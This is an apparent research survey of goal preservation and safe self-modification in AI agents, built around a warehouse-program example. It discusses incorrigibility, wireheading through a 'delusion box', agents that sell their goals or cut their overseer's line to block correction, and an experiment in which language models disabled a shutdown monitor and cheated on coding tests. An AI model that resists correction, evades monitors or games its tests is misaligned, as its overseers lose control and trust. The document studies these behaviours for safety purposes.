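Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how misspecification can undo this solution. A system that is learning its users' values has a reason to obey a shutdown order only if it can learn something from the order about which actions are valuable. Carey describes cases in which a programming error in the reward model removes that reason. In the warehouse, suppose the program considers only two hypotheses, that its users want speed or that they want careful handling. The users order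 it to stop because the noise is keeping the neighbours awake. That order is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the program learns nothing from it and may delete the code that receives orders. Carey suggests looking for designs in which obedience depends on one small, verified module instead of the whole reward model.

A rewrite can weaken learning without switching it off. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits its own update rule to give corrections less weight. If each rewrite halves that weight, after ten rewrites a correction has less than a thousandth of its original effect. The learner may still pass every test of its present behaviour. A learner can also become too flexible. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025)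 describe a program that fits curves to data and switches to more complicated curves whenever this improves the fit. Without a limit, it can eventually fit any finite set of data, including pure noise, so a good fit is no longer evidence that its curve is right. They prove that the usual guarantees of learning survive self-modification only if the complexity of all the models the program could reach has a fixed bound.

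Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* protects learning by making it part of the agent's definition, which the agent can't change. On a real computer, though, the learning code is stored somewhere, and an agent that can rewrite any part of its code can rewrite that too.

### When the terms of a goal disappear

Successful learning can also create a problem for a goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

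The theorem of Everitt and colleagues avoids the problem because its utility function scores histories of actions and percepts, which keep the same form whatever the agent believes. De Blanc considers this solution for agents that maximise a reward signal and finds it unsatisfactory, because designers want changes in the world and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

de Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. Let U be the old utility function and φ a map that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of U over the old states that φ assigns to it. To find φ, an algorithm searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's movements and sensor readings as accurately as possible.

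In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns there are five positions. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. The best map from ten runs of the search matches the two ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and splits the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. The translated goal is still to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

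The same map gives a stranger result if the agent's goal was to stand in the second position from the left. In the new corridor that position is still worth 1, but the middle position is now worth about 0.5, although the old goal gave no partial credit. The old utility function can't determine whether this is still the same goal, because it was never defined for a corridor with five positions. A goal can only stay the same under a particular rule of translation, and somebody has to choose that rule. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

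Some concepts carry over from one model to another more easily than others. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that a hidden variable in its model is recoverable from another agent's model. Separate parts of the data must be independent once the variable is known, and each part must be enough to determine the variable. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting these conditions, because distant regions are independent given the temperature and any one of them reveals it. If a second model makes the same predictions about those regions and has its own variable that explains the correlation between them, that variable determines the temperature, whatever else the second model contains.

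This helps with de Blanc's thermostat, but less with the warehouse. Suppose a better model shows that most orders leave as several parcels on different trucks. An order could count as on time when the first parcel leaves by the deadline, when the last one does, or in proportion to the number that do. All three rules agree for orders with one parcel, the only kind in the old model. The program judges every other rewrite by how well it serves the present goal, but it can't use that test to choose between these rules.

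de Blanc suggests that programmers could prepare for this by writing down a family of possible ontologies and translating the goal into all of them before they switch the agent on. The agent would then have a complete utility function and could judge rewrites by it as before. But this works only if the family includes the model that the agent eventually adopts, so the programmers would have to anticipate what it will discover.

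## What if other actors can read, pay or rewrite the agent?

An outsider who can read an agent's code can give it a good reason to change its goals, because the outsider may treat the agent differently depending on which goal it has stored. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues excludes such differences in treatment by assuming modification-independence.

### Selling a goal

In the earlier example, the warehouse program assigned a value of 9 to keeping its goal and 2 to switching to saving electricity. Suppose a power company that wants to reduce demand offers to pay a contractor to ship orders worth 8 points by the original goal if the program switches. Switching is then worth 2 + 8 = 10, so the program switches. It still foresees the effects of the rewrite and evaluates them by its present goal, as the theorem requires, so the only condition that fails is modification-independence.

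The program can't get the same deal by promising to behave like an electricity saver. The company knows that once the contractor was at work, the program would have an incentive to restart all its robots. The rewrite makes the promise credible only if the company can check it. An undetected fake rewrite is worth 9 + 8 = 17. If the company catches fakes before paying with probability d, faking is worth 9 + 8(1 − d), which is less than 10 only when d is above 7/8.

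Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give three conditions that cover most cases where an agent would change its own utility function because of other actors. The agent expects the change to serve its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent that quickly becomes the most powerful one around doesn't meet the second condition. They predict that fierce competition, by contrast, would push agents to give up nearly all of their original goals and converge on almost the same goal. This is a conjecture, supported by a story and informal reasoning. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can also rely on reputation, although Miller and colleagues note that an agent's reputation is less trustworthy if it can rewrite its goals.

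The agent will still change its goal only when it expects the change to serve its current goal, but this weaker guarantee doesn't protect the original goal through a series of sales. The electricity-saving successor might accept electricity in exchange for adopting a third goal, under which it ships nothing. The original goal would then get only the contractor's 8 points, less than the 9 it started with. The agent will refuse the first sale if it foresees the second.

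The buyer may also be lying. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an agent that is offered an enormous reward for giving up all its future choices. A utility maximiser accepts, and does very badly if it has misjudged the offer. If the power company pays with probability p, switching is worth 2 + 8p, so the program should switch only if p is above 7/8. If the company doesn't pay, the program's successor won't care enough about orders to pursue the debt.

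### Threats and predictors

Threats work the same way. If an extortionist will do 8 points of damage unless the program switches, keeping the goal is worth 1 and switching is worth 2, so the program gives in. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could protect itself in advance by adding a strong aversion to giving in and letting everyone see it, although this is also a change of goal. If the aversion deters nine extortionists in ten and the tenth does the damage anyway, the program expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, compared with 2 if everyone knows that it gives in.

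A predictor can give an agent reason to change how it makes decisions, even if its goal stays the same. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects and treats whatever the action can't influence as fixed. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1,000. A causal agent takes both boxes, because its choice can't change the closed box's contents. The predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

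Suppose the agent learns at eleven o'clock that the predictor will scan its code at noon. A rewrite at eleven can still affect the prediction, so the agent rewrites itself to take only the closed box and gains $999,000. Causal decision theory doesn't tile here, because it recommends its own replacement. The successor will still take both boxes if a predictor scanned the code before eleven, since the rewrite came too late to influence that prediction.

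The updateless agents described earlier don't need the rewrite, because they already act as they would have committed to act. They could also keep a promise to the power company without changing their goal, if the company cares only about their behavior. A company that insists on a different stored goal violates the fairness assumption of the tiling theorems.

### Why a strategist is not noise

Outsiders can't be treated as one more source of chance when they respond to the agent's policy. Suppose the tape supplier from the earlier example charges $2 a roll on nine days in ten and $3 on the tenth. If the high prices came at random, the program would pay $2.10 a roll on average. But the supplier times the high prices to the program's orders, so the program always pays $3. If the program detects this, it can avoid the high price by ordering when stock falls to 300 rolls instead of 200, but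 only until the supplier reads the new code and adjusts. Each time, the program's model fits the data from its old policy but fails once the program acts on it.

Treating outsiders as noise also makes rare faults look harmless. If a successor fails on one barcode in a million and scans 10,000 random barcodes a day, it fails about once every 100 days. But someone who discovers a barcode that causes the failure can print it on every parcel.

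The program therefore has to model the supplier as someone who makes choices, and the supplier may also be modelling the program. AIXI can't represent this situation when the other party is another AIXI, because its hypotheses include only computable environments and AIXI itself is not computable.

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid the circularity. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above some number, even if that program consults the oracle. For example, a program might query the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half, so it can answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, without contradiction.

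In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this device to construct a class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. They proved that agents using Thompson sampling, the exploration method described earlier, come to play approximate Nash equilibria in unknown computable environments with many agents. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. No real computer can implement the oracle exactly, though algorithms can approximate it. An equilibrium can also be bad for the program, since it may include giving in to a credible threat. The result concerns agents that learn from each other's actions, so it doesn't cover a supplier that reads or edits the program's code.

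Results on ordinary learners have similar limits. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other and approach equilibrium if their beliefs don't rule out anything the others will do. Foster and Young showed in 2001 that in some games, perfectly rational players who don't know each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other by any learning rule. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues designed a learner that takes into account how its behaviour will change its opponent's next learning step. Two such learners learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where simpler learners defected. The method needs a good model of how the opponent learns, and the supplier has every reason to hide this.

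### Agents that control their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau first give the agent a "delusion box", which it can program to alter its observations before it receives them. They then let the environment read and write the agent's code.

| Agent | What it maximises | With a delusion box | If the environment can also rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|
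| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal | Sets its reward to the maximum | Acts as if its only goal were to keep its code intact |
| Goal-seeking | Early success, as judged by its observations | Shows itself a success | May find a safe place to use the box, or pursue the real goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Shows itself a predictable sequence | Tries to survive, but the box blinds it to danger |
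| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Avoids constant use of the box | Protects its code so that it can keep learning |

The agent can choose to use the box without being certain that it exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r the average reward without using it. For the reinforcement-learning agent, using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box once P is above 1/(2 − r), which is about 91 percent when r is 0.9. The goal-seeking agent halves the value of success for each step of delay. If real success takes ten steps and a fake takes three, it uses the box once P is above 1/128.

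Ring and Orseau call these results statements rather than theorems because the supporting arguments are less rigorous. Their argument that the reinforcement-learning agent becomes a survival agent considers a simple case where the environment can only leave the agent alone or turn it into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives no reward. Once the box supplies maximum reward at every step, the agent can lose reward only if the environment changes its code. A warehouse program of this kind would defend its code against every outsider and have no reason to ship orders.

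An agent that cares only about survival may also stop exploring. If the environment briefly deletes the agent's code whenever it takes a certain action, the agent eventually stops taking that action and never finds out whether the danger has passed. An outsider could exploit this to keep the agent away from anything the outsider doesn't want it to discover.

Ring and Orseau recommend the knowledge-seeking design because it behaves as intended, but most designers want something other than knowledge. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. The agent is allowed to take an action only if the reward it expects to observe matches what its beliefs about that function imply. Suppose a rigged sensor is certain to report a reward of 1, but the agent thinks there is only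 an even chance that the resulting state deserves it. Because the two probabilities differ, the agent is not allowed to rig the sensor.

Everitt and Hutter prove that, in a model where the agent acts only once, this agent has no incentive to manipulate its reward signal. They assume that the signal is accurate unless the agent itself tampers with it. A competitor who feeds the warehouse program false rewards violates that assumption and could teach the program the wrong goal.

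### When the environment runs the agent

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes further and makes the agent an ordinary part of its environment. In its first model, the agent proposes its next program and the environment determines which program runs. In the second, the environment also performs the agent's computations, as it does for any program running on a computer inside the warehouse.

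Let πₜ be the agent's program at step t, including its memory. The value of the history so far is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ P(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜu(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

where the sum runs over the programs that the environment might produce next, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The formula has no step at which the agent picks the best action. The only maximisation happens at the start, when the designers choose the initial program, up to some maximum length, with the highest value. After that, the environment produces every change, including those we would normally attribute to the agent.

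Little of goal preservation remains in this model. The utility function u is part of the designers' evaluation, and the agent need not represent it. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells that follow simple rules, where u is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. The best initial arrangement protects the heart for as long as possible, whether or not any part of the arrangement stores that aim.

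The best initial program therefore keeps a goal only as far as doing so serves the designers' utility function. If the power company will make its offer, the best program may be one that sells. This is probably the right standard for a designer, but applying it requires a forecast of everything the environment might do to the program. The model doesn't supply one, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we know too little about the universe to write down its probabilities. If the agent itself has to reason about its successors in a similar model, it faces the self-reference problems Fallenstein and Soares describe.

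The model also allows, for every reinforcement-learning agent, a hostile environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore match all the others in every environment, even in the long run. In such an environment, the agent would get more reward by changing into almost any other agent.

### The overseer as an outsider

An embedded agent can predict that people will update its code, which neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can do. But an agent that predicts a correction may try to prevent it. If the warehouse program assigns a probability of one half to its designers replacing its goal, the expected value of its future falls from 9 to 5.5, so it would give up as much as 3.5 to stop them.

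Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, first posted in 2025, gives a four-part construction that turns almost any goal into one under which an agent accepts updates through designated channels, such as a shutdown button. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions are always the same as they would be if the goal were guaranteed to survive those updates.

1. With each action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives, and refusing is free.
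2. The agent estimates how well each action would serve the original goal if it refused updates.
3. The new goal rewards the action by that estimate even if the agent accepts updates, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting.
4. The agent cares only about this immediate reward, which it receives after choosing the action but before carrying it out.

The reward for action a is Q(a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates and Q(a, refuse) if it doesn't, where Q is the expected total reward under the original goal. In the warehouse, suppose the program can cut the line to its overseer, losing 0.5 reward by doing so, and δ is 0.1.

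| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work normally, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Work normally, accept updates | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Cut the line, refuse updates | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Cut the line, accept updates | 8.5 | 8.6 |

The program now does best by working normally and accepting updates. It gains nothing by provoking an update, since it receives the bonus whether or not one arrives.

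Theorem 3.1 shows that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal is "basic", meaning that it places no value on which goal the agent has. It also shows that the agent serves the original goal equally well until someone requests an update. The second result requires Condition 1, under which an action has the same outward effects whatever the agent's goal. Condition 1 is close to modification-independence, so a supplier that reads the program's code can violate it.

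Theorem 3.6 extends the transformation to successors by penalising the agent for creating any that are not corrigible in the same way. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such successors. Theorem 3.5 covers goals that also let people interrupt an action halfway through. It shows that if the agent has a rich enough set of actions, its reward under any such goal can depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on what happens afterwards.

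Hudson tested the idea on three language models with coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they were instructed only to pass the tests and could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 percent of the time. With the transformed goal in the prompt, the figure fell to 1 percent. They still cheated in about 92 percent of cases, so the transformation made them accept shutdown but did not improve their goal.

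### Can the overseer's channel carry the weight?

The transformation depends on the agent's ability to refuse updates reliably. Suppose refusal fails one time in five. With an even chance of an update, the program has a 10 percent chance of losing its goal even if it tries to refuse, so working normally is worth 9 − 0.1 × 7 = 8.3. Cutting the line is still worth 8.5, so the program cuts it. Hudson's post *Defining corrigible and useful goals* suggests calculating the reward conditional on the refusal also succeeding, which would restore the value to 9.

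The program must also lose value by cutting the line. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage blocking updates when doing so loses no value, and the program may also block them as a side effect. If the fastest robot route breaks the overseer's cable and is worth 9.05, the program chooses it over a normal route worth 9. The designers need a channel that the program can't disrupt, by accident or on purpose, without losing a lot of value.

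The agent may still resist anyone who tries to change it outside the designated channel. This helps against intruders, but the agent could also resist a firefighter who cuts the power. An intruder who steals the overseer's password can change the goal without resistance, because the agent accepts whatever comes through the designated channel. The security of the goal therefore depends on the people and machines that control that channel.

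The transformation doesn't stop the program from selling its goal. It rewards each outward action by how well that action would serve the original goal if the program refused updates. Under the power company's offer, switching is worth 10 by that measure and staying is worth 9, so the transformed program also switches. Theorem 4.1 shows that the transformed program has no incentive to change its goal to collect more reward afterwards, but here the reward for choosing the sale already includes its benefit.

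The post lists its reliance on causal decision theory among its biggest theoretical limitations. Hudson expects reinforcement learning to produce causal agents by default, at least until they can modify themselves. If a predictor announces that it will scan such an agent at noon, the agent has a reason to modify itself.

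## Can tests and statistics replace proof in approving a change?

Tests can replace proof if designers accept a small risk of approving a bad change and if the tests measure what the designers care about. The Gödel machine's standard of formal proof would block most updates to the warehouse program. Engineers usually run the old and new versions on the same tasks and keep the one that scores better. No automatic procedure can judge every possible rewrite correctly, but statistics can limit how often a procedure approves a bad one.

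### A rewrite that defeats its own test

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no acceptance test is both sound and complete. A test is sound if it approves only real improvements, and complete if it approves all of them. They treat a test as a program that always halts with a yes or a no. Either property is easy to get alone, since a test that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete.

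The proof needs only a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let p be the current program, which outputs 0 and so scores 0, and let V be any acceptance test. The proposed rewrite, q, works as follows:

1. It runs V on the question of whether q should replace p.
2. If V approves, q outputs 0.
3. If V rejects, q outputs 1.

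If V approves q, then q scores 0 and V has approved something no better than p. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and V has rejected an improvement. This q must refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. In the warehouse, q would be a rewrite that carries a copy of the approval software, runs that copy on q's own code, and ships orders only if the software rejects it.

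The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. It also works if the test only has to pick an improvement from a list that contains one. The list can consist of copies of p and one candidate that outputs 0 if the test picks it and 1 otherwise.

Letting the test use randomness doesn't help. Suppose a test flips coins, halts whatever they show, and is right at least two times in three on each proposal. A deterministic program could then work through every possible sequence of flips, add up the exact probability of approval, and approve when it is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete test, which is impossible. Keeping the test secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. The theorem covers only programs, so it doesn't apply to a test that consults a person.

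Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical tools are old and that their first theorem is close to Rice's theorem of 1953. Their theorem is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out good tests for a limited range of rewrites. Most designers would give up completeness, because missing an improvement usually does less harm than adopting a bad change that every later version inherits. A Gödel machine with true axioms already works this way, never adopting a bad rewrite but missing infinitely many good ones.

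### What a time limit hides

Both guarantees hold again if the designers set limits in advance. Suppose the test considers at most B candidates, gives the proposer a fixed time to produce each one, and runs each candidate for at most T steps. It can then try them all and pick the first that beats the current program within T steps. The self-referring rewrite fails because running the whole test takes longer than T steps, so a candidate that contains the test runs out of time and scores 0.

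The guarantees now concern the score within the time limit, which may differ from the score the designers want. Moser and colleagues construct a series of rewrites in which the two move in opposite directions. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

| Rewrites approved | Solved in time | Solved too slowly for the test | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
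| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each rewrite speeds up one task and breaks another that the program had been solving slowly. The test's results are always correct by its own measure, and nobody is trying to fool it. Retesting with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest doing this periodically. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer learned when the longer tests take place.

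### A budget for mistakes

Even a test that measures the right thing can give a wrong result by chance. A new dispatch rule may look good because it ran during a quiet week. Statisticians limit this risk by choosing a level α, the highest acceptable probability of approving a change that doesn't help. A common choice is 5 percent, but the risk of approving at least one useless change grows with the number of tests. If the program proposes 40 useless changes and each has an independent 5 percent chance of approval, that risk is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent.

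Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, control this with an error budget. The designers choose δ, the probability they will tolerate of ever approving a change that isn't an improvement, and each test spends part of it. The kth test might use the level

αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the levels δ/(k(k + 1)) never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. With δ at 0.05, the first test has a level of 2.5 percent, the tenth about 0.05 percent and the hundredth about 0.0005 percent. Each test uses up its share of δ whether or not the change passes.

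Theorem 1 in the paper assumes that, given everything that happened before the kth test, a candidate that is no improvement passes with probability at most αₖ. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so if the αₖ sum to at most δ, the probability that any such candidate ever passes is also at most δ. The tests don't have to be independent, so the program may study its past rejections before making its next proposal.

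As a corollary, if the objective stays fixed and the program changes only when a candidate passes the test, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every approved change is a real improvement and the true score never falls. This guarantee is weaker than the original Gödel machine's, because the test doesn't check whether the program would do better to keep searching. It also doesn't guarantee that the program will find any improvements.

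One suitable test works like a series of bets. For each case, let X be the new version's score minus the old version's, a number between −1 and 1. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it by 1 + λX after each case, where λ is a fixed fraction. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The test approves the change when the money reaches 1/α, which is 40 units for the first change and 202,000 for the hundredth. The designers can check the total after every case and stop whenever they like, whereas an ordinary test with a fixed sample size loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking and stops when the results happen to look good.

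### The price of evidence

Wu and colleagues also calculate how much data is enough for a simple test with a fixed sample size. If the true average gain is μ and the designers accept a probability β of missing it, the test needs slightly more than

n = (2/μ²)(√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

cases. Suppose a new dispatch rule raises the share of orders that leave on time by 2 percentage points, so μ is 0.02. With δ at 0.05 and a 90 percent chance of detecting the gain, about 59,000 cases are enough on the first attempt and about 126,000 on the hundredth. At 1,000 comparisons a day, that is two months and four months. A more efficient test might need less. The small gain does more to raise the cost than the shrinking error level does, since halving the gain quadruples the number of cases.

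If every test has the same limit on its data, approvals eventually stop. Wu and colleagues prove this for a broad class of tests, including any that use at most a fixed number of win-or-lose trials. The expected number of approvals over the program's life is finite, even if good proposals keep coming. Their bound is far too large to help predict when the last approval will happen. A designer can avoid the result by collecting more evidence for later changes, if the delay is acceptable for the warehouse.

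The 2026 revision of the paper compares several approval rules in simulations of 40 rounds, with 2,000 runs each. In one simulation, a program chooses how finely to divide an interval when it calculates 36 integrals. When eight trial tasks were enough for approval, 76.5 percent of the runs approved at least one harmful change. With the error budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8 to 77.7 percent, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. Separate tests at 5 percent also approved no harmful changes, needed fewer evaluations than the error budget and reached a very slightly higher final success rate. When the integrals had to be more accurate, even the rule with eight trial tasks approved no harmful changes.

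In another set of simulations, testing each change separately at the 5 percent level approved a useless or harmful change in at most 3.95 percent of runs, far below the 87 percent given by the simple calculation. The rate was lower because many proposals were good or failed a short screening, and because the betting test errs much less often than its nominal level. The error budget reduced the rate to 0.2 percent or less, but nearly all the errors it prevented were approvals of changes with no effect. It also blocked useful changes. When the larger improvements were worth 0.10, the program adopted about 0.3 useful changes per run with the budget and 1.3 without it. The budget is easiest to justify where a single bad approval could do lasting damage.

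Wu and colleagues also applied the procedure to a real image classifier. The first change, a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 random test draws and was adopted. The next change had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in the test, so it was not adopted. These two attempts show that the procedure can run, but are too few to measure how often it errs. Wu and colleagues no longer count several positive results from earlier experiments as certified improvements, because the recorded evidence doesn't support them.

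Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds a similar test into SEA, a larger system that revises the prompts and tools around a language model but leaves the model unchanged. On 52 software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the full system solved 34 with GPT-5.5, compared with 29 when its algorithms were off. With GLM 5.2, it solved 28 with the algorithms on and 24 with them off.

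These gains are not evidence about the statistical test for edits, which was off during the full runs because one round took about 90 minutes. When Sengupta ran that test alone, no edits passed, so the system was effectively the same one that had solved 29 bugs, yet it solved 36. Chance can therefore produce a difference of seven, which is larger than either reported gain, and each figure comes from a single run.

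A system can also stall because it generates no useful changes to test. According to Wu and colleagues, *Safe Harness Self-Evolution* (Cai and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate bottleneck from failing to certify useful changes.

### Selection without insight

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding system that edits its own code and builds on the versions that do well on benchmarks. It uses neither proofs nor an error budget. Each edit starts from a failed task, but *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) found no sign in 145 edits from the system's public logs that it improves by learning from these failures. The edits repaired the failure that prompted them 8.3 percent of the time, and the same version's other failures 11.6 percent of the time. The comparison is fair because the system picked each failure at random. The study had about an 89 percent chance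 of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points.

The average edit achieved little. In the main run on SWE-bench, a typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. Yet the best version solved 50 percent of its tasks. A simulation of the process used edits that were as likely to hurt as to help on average, but varied as much as the real ones. Selection alone brought its median best score to 51 percent. In a run where every working version replaced its parent regardless of score, the simulation reached 24 percent and the real system reached 23 percent.

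Other explanations remain possible, since He set the simulation's parameters from the same logs. But if selection is enough to explain the progress, the system's improvement depends on the test used for selection, and a test that rewards the wrong thing will produce it even if no one intends that.

The test also has to cover more than the fault that prompted the change. In another of He's experiments, a small language model revised its own instructions after seeing one question it had got wrong. Of 27 revisions, 14 fixed that question, but only 4 raised the score on the full set of 180, and the average score fell by 19 points. Many revisions had damaged a line about the length and format of answers. Under more lenient scoring, the average loss was still about 10 points. Testing only the original question would have approved 14 revisions, at least 10 of which did not raise the full-set score.

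### Losses too small to fail a test

Designers don't always require a change to improve performance. If the warehouse program needs a security patch, they may accept any patch that doesn't noticeably slow deliveries. Suppose they approve changes that reduce deliveries by at most 5 orders a day. These small losses add up over many approvals, even if every test gives the right answer.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied this gradual decline, known as bio-creep, in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Wu and colleagues credit them with an earlier method of limiting the probability of any bad approval, and with noticing that such methods approve less and less over time. The policies in the 2021 paper compare a new model with already approved models. In the warehouse, the designers could require every version to stay within 5 orders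 a day of the original 900, which would limit the total loss to 5 orders a day however many patches they installed.

An error budget doesn't prevent bio-creep, because it limits only wrong approvals, and the approvals that cause bio-creep are correct by the designers' own standard. SEA's test has a setting for the largest loss allowed, so losses could accumulate there too if the setting is above zero.

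Averages can hide a decline in one part of the work. If a new dispatch rule gets 30 more ordinary parcels out on time but 10 fewer refrigerated ones, it passes a test that counts only the total sent on time. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that a gain across a mixture of past tasks doesn't guarantee that performance holds up in each group of tasks. To protect the refrigerated orders, the designers need a separate test for them, with its own data and its own share of the permitted error.

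### Using the same data twice

All these calculations assume that the test cases have had no influence on the candidate. If the warehouse program tries 500 dispatch rules on last month's orders and submits the best, those orders are no longer fair evidence, because the winning rule may only suit chance features of that month. Wei and colleagues therefore require fresh cases in every round. They name two existing systems, HarnessBank and Self-Harness, whose checks during the search reuse old tasks and so lack the independence that the statistics need.

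Fresh test cases take a lot of work to produce, and one way to need fewer is to reuse them. Wu and colleagues keep a fixed pool of cases and draw from it at random for each test, after the candidate is final. The guarantee then covers only performance on that pool, so the program may slowly get better at those cases without getting better at any others.

Wang and colleagues instead limit what the program may become, so that the complexity of its models stays within a fixed bound. They measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a family of models can label in every possible way. Their "Two-Gate" rule approves a change only if it meets both of these conditions:

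- The new model belongs to a family that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K.
- Its error on the validation data is lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ.

Here ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any model in the family. It is roughly proportional to √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation cases and δ is the accepted probability of failure. Because ε covers every model in the family simultaneously, the program can use the same validation data for any number of changes. The true improvement is at least τ after subtracting ε for each of the two models. If the program starts with an error of 10 percent, the best model in the family has an error of 4 percent and τ is half a percentage point, the program can approve at most 12 changes.

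The designers have to limit the complexity of everything the program might ever adopt, not just of each proposal. A program that stores one fixed list of answers has almost no flexibility, but the family of all such programs can fit any data. The designers also have to set the limit before they see the validation data, which makes a program that invents new kinds of models hard to certify this way.

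### When the test and the world differ

A certificate obtained by testing concerns a particular score, averaged over a particular distribution of cases. Wei and colleagues add a term for the case in which the evaluator's score differs from the true one. If the difference is at most η for each version, a change is safe to approve when its measured gain is greater than

√(2 ln(KT/δ)/m) + 2η,

where K is now the number of candidates per round, T the number of rounds and m the number of fresh cases in each. With 5 candidates, 100 rounds, 50,000 cases and δ at 0.05, the first term is about 0.019. If η is 0.02, the measured gain must exceed 0.059. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second at 0.04.

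Someone also has to find η by checking the evaluator against independent evidence. In Moser and colleagues' ten-task example, the original program has a measured score of 0 and a true score of 100 percent, so η is 1. The required gain is then above 2, which no change can achieve. Wei and colleagues' rule would therefore have rejected the whole harmful series, but only if somebody had known how much the time limit distorted the measured scores.

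The distribution of cases can be wrong as well. In the warehouse, only one rule can dispatch a given order, so comparing two rules directly means replaying recorded orders in a simulator. The certificate then applies only to the simulator and last year's customers. Real orders may change in December, or because of the rewrite itself, as when the tape supplier adjusts its prices to the new code. Sengupta allows for such reactions by subtracting a penalty from the estimated gain. The penalty is the distance between the old and new distributions of scores, multiplied by a number that represents how strongly the environment responds. Designers have to guess that number, and Sengupta does not prove that the corrected test is safe when the program generates its own proposals and data. Designers could also require a gain under every distribution in some set, which would make approval harder.

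Even with the right distribution, an average can hide a rare disaster. A fault that affects one order in 100,000 has about a 55 percent chance of not appearing in 59,000 test cases. If it does appear, it barely changes the average, because the score counts an order that starts a fire the same as any other late order. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses.

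The designers must also test what they intend to change. Wu and colleagues distinguish a trained model from the procedure that produced it. Testing one trained model on new cases shows how good that model is, but the same procedure might produce a poor one next time. If a rewrite changes how the warehouse program learns, the designers need evidence from many fresh runs of the learning process, and each run may take days.

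### Who may change the test?

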